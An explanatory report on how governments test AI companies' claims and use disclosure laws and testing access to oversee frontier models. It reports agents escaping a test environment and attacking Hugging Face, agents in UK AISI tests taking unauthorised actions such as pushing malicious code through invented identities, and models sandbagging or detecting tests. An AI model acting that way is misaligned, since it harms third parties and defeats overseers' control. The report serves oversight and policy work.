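# How governments check AI companies' claims and decide how strictly to oversee them

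## What AI companies claim and why governments check

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models make public claims about what a model can do, how it compares with a competitor's, how well it refuses dangerous requests and how likely it is to cause serious harm. Officials rely on these claims when they buy software, write rules or decide whether a new release needs attention. Most of the claims that matter to them concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, though each law sets its own threshold for the term.

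For many other products, a public body does its own testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of cars, which the US road safety agency crashes into walls with dummies inside. The agency publishes the data and sets national standards. Governments have mostly not built such systems for AI, as The New York Times noted in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They have a handful of new testing bodies instead, and those in the United States and Britain depend largely on AI companies' cooperation.

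### The kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do, often given as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report put the model around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later showed that this figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it once. Compared with July test takers, the same answers ranked below the 69th percentile.

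Many capability claims compare one model with another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, even if officials later learn that the developer understated its abilities.

Safeguard claims concern how well a model or service blocks harmful use. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in early 2025 that new filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in automated tests. That figure covers only the attacks tried in those tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, got past the safeguards of every system it tested in its first two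 years, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours from one generation of models to the next. A company can therefore truthfully say that its safeguards have improved a great deal even though a determined attacker can still get past them within hours.

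A risk claim is a statement about how likely a model is to cause serious harm, given its capabilities and safeguards. In August 2024, OpenAI rated the overall risk of its GPT-4o model "medium" on its own scale. Under its rules at the time, the company could not sell a model that stayed above medium after safeguards, so it had a commercial interest in the rating it assigned. A company can also claim that a model is too risky to release publicly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but withheld it from the public, citing fears that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

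The distinction matters because evidence for one kind of claim does not carry over to another. A high score on a biology exam shows that an AI model has a capability. Whether that capability is dangerous depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it, and on who those people are and what else they would need. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that the institute's staff cannot turn test results into a risk assessment without a detailed model of how a capability leads to harm.

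Where a company makes a claim affects how precise it is and what happens if it is false. Technical reports and "system cards", the documents in which developers describe a model's tests, usually give the most detail. Advertisements tend to give a test score without the conditions under which it was achieved. A statement in a bid for a government contract can become a term of that contract, and one in a filing to investors falls under securities law. Executives' claims in testimony are often the vaguest. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." An official who sees a claim in a sales presentation would do well to find the most detailed version the company has published and check which conditions the presentation left out.

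### What companies know and what they gain

A developer knows what went into its model's training data, which tests it ran and which results it left out, but outsiders mostly do not. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Without this information, even a simple benchmark score is hard to interpret. If the questions or answers were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may be recalling answers it could not have worked out. Testers guard against this with held-out benchmarks, which they keep private so that models cannot train on them.

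Companies also have more time and expertise for testing their models than governments do. A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that a tester uses to bring out its full ability. A developer can refine these for months, while the AI Security Institute planned for a few days of testing at its lightest level and several weeks at its most thorough. The institute acknowledged that it was a long way from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a well-motivated user could get from a model. It is also constrained in recruitment, because it pays up to £145,000 a year below senior level, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

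A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform in a test (sandbagging). Either can make the result a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. The developer is better placed than outsiders to notice, because it has access to the training process and far more records of the model at work.

AI companies have an incentive to make their models look capable to buyers and investors but harmless to regulators. Buyers and investors pay for ability, and by May 2026 Anthropic was approaching a valuation of $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. Regulators respond to danger by delaying models or placing conditions on them. The same company may therefore want a hospital to believe that its model reasons like an expert biologist and a security agency to believe that the model would be of little use to a bioterrorist.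 Both claims can be true, but the company benefits from being believed even when they are false.

Warning that a model is dangerous can also be a way to advertise how powerful it is. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over worries about misuse. It released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then. Sceptics can still point to that episode. In the Mythos announcement, the developer also declared its model too dangerous to release, but this time a government tester, UK AISI, had access and published findings six days later. In the same period, UK AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. A warning can therefore be good publicity and still be right. A company's motive to exaggerate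 gives officials a reason to test its claim, but they can't predict the result from that motive.

Markets correct some of these claims without government help. A firm that buys a model for programming will find out within weeks whether the model can program, and rivals quickly rerun flattering benchmarks. Customers have much less reason to check whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, and no easy lawful way to do so. If a developer understates that risk, the error may stay hidden until someone is hurt, and the victims may not be customers. The case for public checking is therefore strongest for claims about safeguards and risks, and about capabilities, such as hacking, that bear directly on them. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute.

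### Three public bodies

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The new centre was to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign models and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The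 centre's stated mission supports the claim about speed and competitiveness better than the claim about moving away from long-term risk and public accountability, since it still includes tests for weapons-related risks.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October the centre had taken its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still works through voluntary agreements with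 developers.

The US centre's circumstances have changed more than its mandate. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a similar account from the news site The Information, which also relied on unnamed officials. Critics fear findings unwelcome to the industry could be softened, while others expect a centre closer to the president to gain standing and perhaps money. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening because there are no new reports.

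American bodies other than CAISI also judge AI models' capabilities. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the government finds that its cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and gives NIST a consulting role.

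Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, and the British government describes its testing team as the largest of any state-backed AI body. The institute is a directorate of a government department, with no regulatory powers, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. By 12 October it was testing the latest models again, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps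 up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers behind it than its British and American counterparts, which must usually ask companies to cooperate. The European Commission created the office within its own administration in 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legal power does not supply technical skill, however, and the British institute has built up one of the longest public records of testing without such powers.

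### Writing a claim down so that a test can refute it

Whatever powers officials have, they can't disprove a vague claim such as "as good as o1", because whoever made it can always reply that the tester used the wrong version or the wrong task. Preventing this means settling seven details in writing before testing begins. The table gives illustrative entries for a claim that DeepSeek's R1 matches OpenAI's o1 at mathematics.

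| What to fix | Entry for the claim |
|---|---|
| Model version | The full R1 model of January 2025, run from the downloaded parameters |
| Settings | Same prompts, same limit on answer length and no outside tools for both models |
| Safeguards | As supplied by each developer, with refusals counted separately |
| Task | 500 competition-style problems, written after both models were trained and kept private |
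| Comparator | The o1 version of 17 December 2024, run by the same tester |
| Measure | Share of problems solved at the first attempt |
| Refuting result | R1 scores lower by more than 5 percentage points, by a margin too large for chance |

DeepSeek's own report was more careful than most of the publicity that followed. It limited the comparison to reasoning tasks and named the December version of o1, but nearly every result in the comparison was still open to doubt. DeepSeek used OpenAI's published scores for o1, explaining that access to OpenAI's service was difficult from mainland China, so no single tester had run both models under the same conditions. One of the main benchmarks, the 2024 edition of an American school mathematics competition known as AIME, had been public for almost a year, long enough for its problems to reach training data. DeepSeek also released several much smaller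 models with "R1" in their names, and an updated R1 that May, so a supplier offering "R1" might mean any of them.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on that benchmark and o1 scored 79.2 percent. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is less than a fifth of one problem. A rough calculation shows that 30 problems are too few to distinguish such close scores. If two models each have an 80 percent chance of solving a problem and each tries *n* different problems once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). With 30 problems, that is about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of roughly 20 points either way. Repeated attempts narrow the margin somewhat, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 500 problems, which is the figure in the table. Giving both models the same problems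 usually reduces the number needed.

The calculation also shows why the result that would refute the claim has to be set before the test. A small test will nearly always find "no significant difference", and a supplier can present that as proof of equality. With a 5-point limit set in writing, the claim is refuted if the whole margin of error lies below the limit, and it stands for this task if the whole margin lies above. If the margin straddles the limit, the test was too small to decide. How large the limit should be depends on the use. A school might accept 5 points, while an agency that screens software for security flaws might not.

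Safeguards affect a hacking test much more than a mathematics test, because a well-guarded model may refuse hacking tasks. If the scoring treats refusal as failure, a less guarded rival will look more capable. The AI Security Institute notes that measuring underlying ability may require testers to get around the safeguards. Officials should therefore decide whether they are asking what the model can do or what the service will let an ordinary user do, and write a separate claim for each.

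Whether a model is "as good as the leading American models" can depend entirely on when those models were released. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The claim would be accurate for these two models if the buyer was thinking of American models from several months earlier, but wrong if the buyer meant those currently on sale. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek and Z.ai models also compare them with named rivals.

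The last row is hard to apply to risk claims. Nobody can stage a biological attack to see whether a model makes one more likely, so testers use safer substitute tasks and then have to argue that these resemble the real thing. The available evidence doesn't make that argument easy. In November 2026 UK AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An official can still ask a company that calls its model low-risk to name, in advance, the test result or incident that would change that assessment.

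## What companies must disclose

Governments can check a company's claim with the least effort by requiring the company to write down its evidence. The company then does most of the work, and officials can read the evidence carefully instead of running a laboratory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives another reason to start with disclosure, which is that regulating too early may lock in measures that don't work, while regulating too late leaves the public exposed. California therefore chose to make companies produce evidence about risks first and to base later rules on it. This approach follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose slogan was "trust but verify".

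A published document is useful even before anyone tests the model. It records the company's claim on a specific date, so readers can notice if the company later changes it, and a regulator or court can hold the company to what it wrote. But the company still chooses what to test and how to describe the result.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act are in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All four laws put their heaviest duties on developers above a size threshold.

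### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. In it, the company must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. It must also cover risks from its own internal use of a model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

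The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

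A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

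Some documents go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential portal that receives these summaries. The public can use the same portal to report incidents.

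Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

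- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a breach of the act or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

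These strong protections apply only to "covered employees", a small group whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

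The fine for a breach is up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company at the act's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the act but can't be fined under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of the wording of California's law, including the definition of an incident and the rules on redaction.

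The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after concluding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

New York also requires slightly more in the framework. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The difference may matter little on its own, but the New York office can write regulations and add reporting requirements, such as information after an incident, so it could require better documents without new legislation.

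Large developers must file a statement every two years that identifies their main owners and names people who will answer officials' questions. They also pay a share of the office's running costs. A developer that operates without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A company that fails to publish, report or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

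New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included whistleblower protection and third-party audits, but the final version dropped both. Employees in New York have to rely on general employment law.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about its model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes further duties for providers of the most advanced models. These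 providers must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Companies sign it voluntarily, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A provider that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

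Under the Code's safety chapter of July 2025, a signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each of its most advanced models by the time of release. The office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days for a model report if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. Officials receive these documents without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Companies publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. In California, companies publish the main documents but don't routinely give the state unredacted copies.

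Under the Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's parameters), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The harm can be far below California's catastrophic scale.

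EU whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It protects workers, including contractors and former staff, whether or not they work on safety. The AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool for them and a separate channel for companies that build on others' models.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
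| Published | Framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Training-content summary; safety summaries where needed |
| Sent to officials | Summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus ownership and contacts | Documentation on request; framework and model reports from signatories |
| Redactions | Allowed, with reasons | Same | Almost none in signatories' reports to officials |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
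| Whistleblowers | Mainly safety staff | No special protection | Workers in general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What companies have published so far

Two reviews from late 2025 provide a baseline for company disclosure just before SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the fall may partly reflect a harder test, because the researchers revised their questions between editions. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models in use.

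The second review, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), looked at each company's incident reporting. OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. The reviewers found no published framework for reporting serious incidents from Google DeepMind, but they found a conditional passage about notifying governments. Both reviews measure what companies say about themselves, so a company could do well in them and still have poor safeguards.

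In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early complaint under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 prohibits large developers from violating their own frameworks, so the case depended on how to interpret OpenAI's wording.

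### The incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

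California said that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), although it looks like the kind of event an incident-reporting law exists for. The law has four categories of reportable incident. Two require death or injury, so they exclude an attack on a company's computers that kills or injures nobody. The third covers catastrophic harm, which must result from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth covers deception of the developer, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could argue about whether the attack meets that condition. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic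 Risk?* (2026).

Another weakness is that California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its models closely. New York's 72-hour deadline also depends on what the developer knows. Neither deadline would have started running while OpenAI was unaware of the attack.

A wider gap concerns near misses, or events that could have been much worse. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires companies to report them, according to a study by Gomez and colleagues cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The study also found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. In ten test runs, UK AISI recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people,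 and OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of agents acting without permission. Officials and the public know about these events largely because the testers chose to describe them.

California has not published findings from its own incident reports. The first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. If the state counts incidents as it did in the Hugging Face case, the summary may contain very few.

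State officials have instead drawn conclusions from the public cases. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include wider incident reporting and baseline standards set by the state. Bauer-Kahan's bill, introduced in December 2026, would lower the casualty threshold from 50 to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. In August, OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

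Enforcement has so far relied on older legal tools. California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company in November. The front page of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

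The EU has acted less publicly. Its AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal demands and fines for cases that dialogue doesn't settle, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These talks can improve a company's practice without a long legal fight, but outsiders can't see what the company conceded. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had met the first autonomous intrusion with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

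### How to read a disclosure

General wording is the most common weakness, and SB 53 does little to prevent it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures and only required companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" for "sufficiently capable" models can therefore comply. Readers can check whether the framework names a test result that would force the company to delay a release or add a safeguard. If it names none, the company has kept the decision entirely to itself. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests also checking how conditions combine, because "high capability and long-range autonomy" commits a company to much less than "high capability or long-range autonomy".

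Missing methods are harder to notice because the results can look precise. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so a company can report that a model "did not cross the threshold" without saying how hard it tried to find out. Readers should look for the number of attempts and for details that make the claim testable, such as the model version and settings. A company that reports testing by an outside organisation should also state how long the testing lasted and what access the testers had, because "external experts evaluated the model" would be true even if they spent a single afternoon with the public version.

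When a company redacts a document, it is useful to look at what remains. A company has good reason to hide the instructions for a jailbreak or the exact questions in a bioweapons test, but much less reason to hide how many questions there were or whether the model passed. Californian law requires companies to describe what they removed, so a redaction without a description is a reason to question the company. But a company can avoid redacting by never writing the detail down, so a document without redactions may still contain little detail. The best way to tell is to compare it with a rival's report on a similar model.

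Late reports leave buyers and officials without evidence when they most need it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published a model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires a company to publish the report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others. Comparing the dates of the two announcements will usually show whether it did. The deadline doesn't apply to internal use, which can go on for months before a release, or to access given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, because neither counts as deployment. The company's framework also explains when it considers a model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. If an upgrade ships under an old name with no new document, readers can check that passage to see whether the company's own criteria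 called for one.

### Paperwork or safety?

Critics say these laws produce paperwork rather than safety. A developer can publish a framework, file its summaries on time and still run a dangerous experiment with weak safeguards. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a campaign group, said that SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, the law may also give its lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of it.

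The events of 2026 support part of this criticism. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the attack or require anyone to report it. The law's fines are also too small to change the plans of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that written statements matter most after something goes wrong. California's lawyers point out that OpenAI publicly promised strict control and constant oversight, yet they allege that it ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. Without those promises on record, it would have been harder for the lawyers to argue that the company misled anyone. Disclosure also alerts officials to risks they would not know to look for, because the staff who see them first have somewhere to report them.

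The reply is weaker when the aim is to prevent harm. A document can only prevent harm if somebody reads it in time and can act on it, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a release. Companies will also still have an incentive to promise little unless they must meet a minimum that they can't avoid through careful wording. New York's office may be able to set one by regulation from January. In California, the governor's advisers want the state to set a minimum and require independent testing. Newsom has told agencies to speed up work under two new laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems and the other on a public register of AI auditors.

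## How governments get access to models

A company's published documents describe only the tests it chose to run. Officials who want to check the company's claims have to test the model themselves, and what they can find out depends on how much access the developer gives them. EU law lets officials demand access. American and British testers mostly need the developer's consent, unless the developer has already put the model's parameters online.

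### Levels of access

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | What an ordinary user can get from the model | Abilities behind the refusals |
| Early access | The same, while the developer can still change the release | Changes made after the test |
| Safeguards switched off | Something closer to the model's full ability | How well the safeguards work |
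| Weights (the model's parameters) | What the model can do after further training, and some of its inner workings | What went into the original training |
| Internal records | Contamination, unpublished test results, incidents inside the company | Whatever the company never measured |

Testing through an ordinary account on the public service is the right way to check a claim about the safeguards on the product people use. It is less suited to measuring ability, because the model may refuse the task and the developer can change the service between tests without telling anyone. Early access lets testers find a weakness before the public can exploit it. But developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers need to record which version they had and repeat a few tests on the released version.

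Developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. How a developer removes a safeguard depends on its type. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and a developer can turn these off for a single account. Others are part of the model itself, which learned in training to refuse some requests, and removing these usually takes a specially trained version.

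This kind of access has its own dangers. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs in UK AISI's July 2026 tests. These agents had internet access and no hacking filters. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. Ordinary customers don't get those settings, so the tests are weak evidence of how often agents would take such actions in the commercial service.

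Testers who have the weights on their own computers can train the model further to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards or make it better at a dangerous task. They can also ask it classified questions without the developer seeing them. Companies have a reason to refuse to share the weights, since a thief who got them would have the product. A less drastic option is for the developer to make the model available inside a secure government facility. NIST says its agreements support testing in classified environments.

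With a company's internal records, a government can find out things that testing can't show, such as whether the test questions were in the training data or whether the model misbehaved during months of use inside the company. Governments, including Britain's, rarely get these records.

### Downloading open-weight models

Officials can download the weights of an open-weight model without anyone's permission. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so running the full version requires an expensive server. The developer can't watch the tests, cut them short or insist on confidentiality. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026, and Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits its work with exposing significant security flaws that businesses could then avoid.

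Downloading an open-weight model gives officials none of the developer's records. It also doesn't show how the developer's own online service behaves, because the service may have extra filters. Officials get the weights when everyone else does, which is too late to prevent a dangerous release. Early access would therefore be worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still add a filter or shut down the service after a bad result.

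### The American route

The United States has two voluntary arrangements, one run by its testing centre, CAISI, and one created by the president. CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. NIST said the earlier agreements had been renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests.

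These agreements bind companies only loosely. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law requires federal officials or AI companies to act on what CAISI finds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

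President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It deals only with cyber capabilities, while CAISI's agreements also allow tests for other national security risks. The White House gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials test the model's hacking abilities on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it exceeds the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
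3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The length was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). UK AISI planned several weeks for its most thorough tests, so 30 days allows about one careful round, with little time to fix a problem and test again.

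Staffing may be a bigger constraint than time. CISA, one of the three agencies setting up the tests, has lost a third of its staff under this administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the scheme will miss some models if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies define "covered" models too narrowly.

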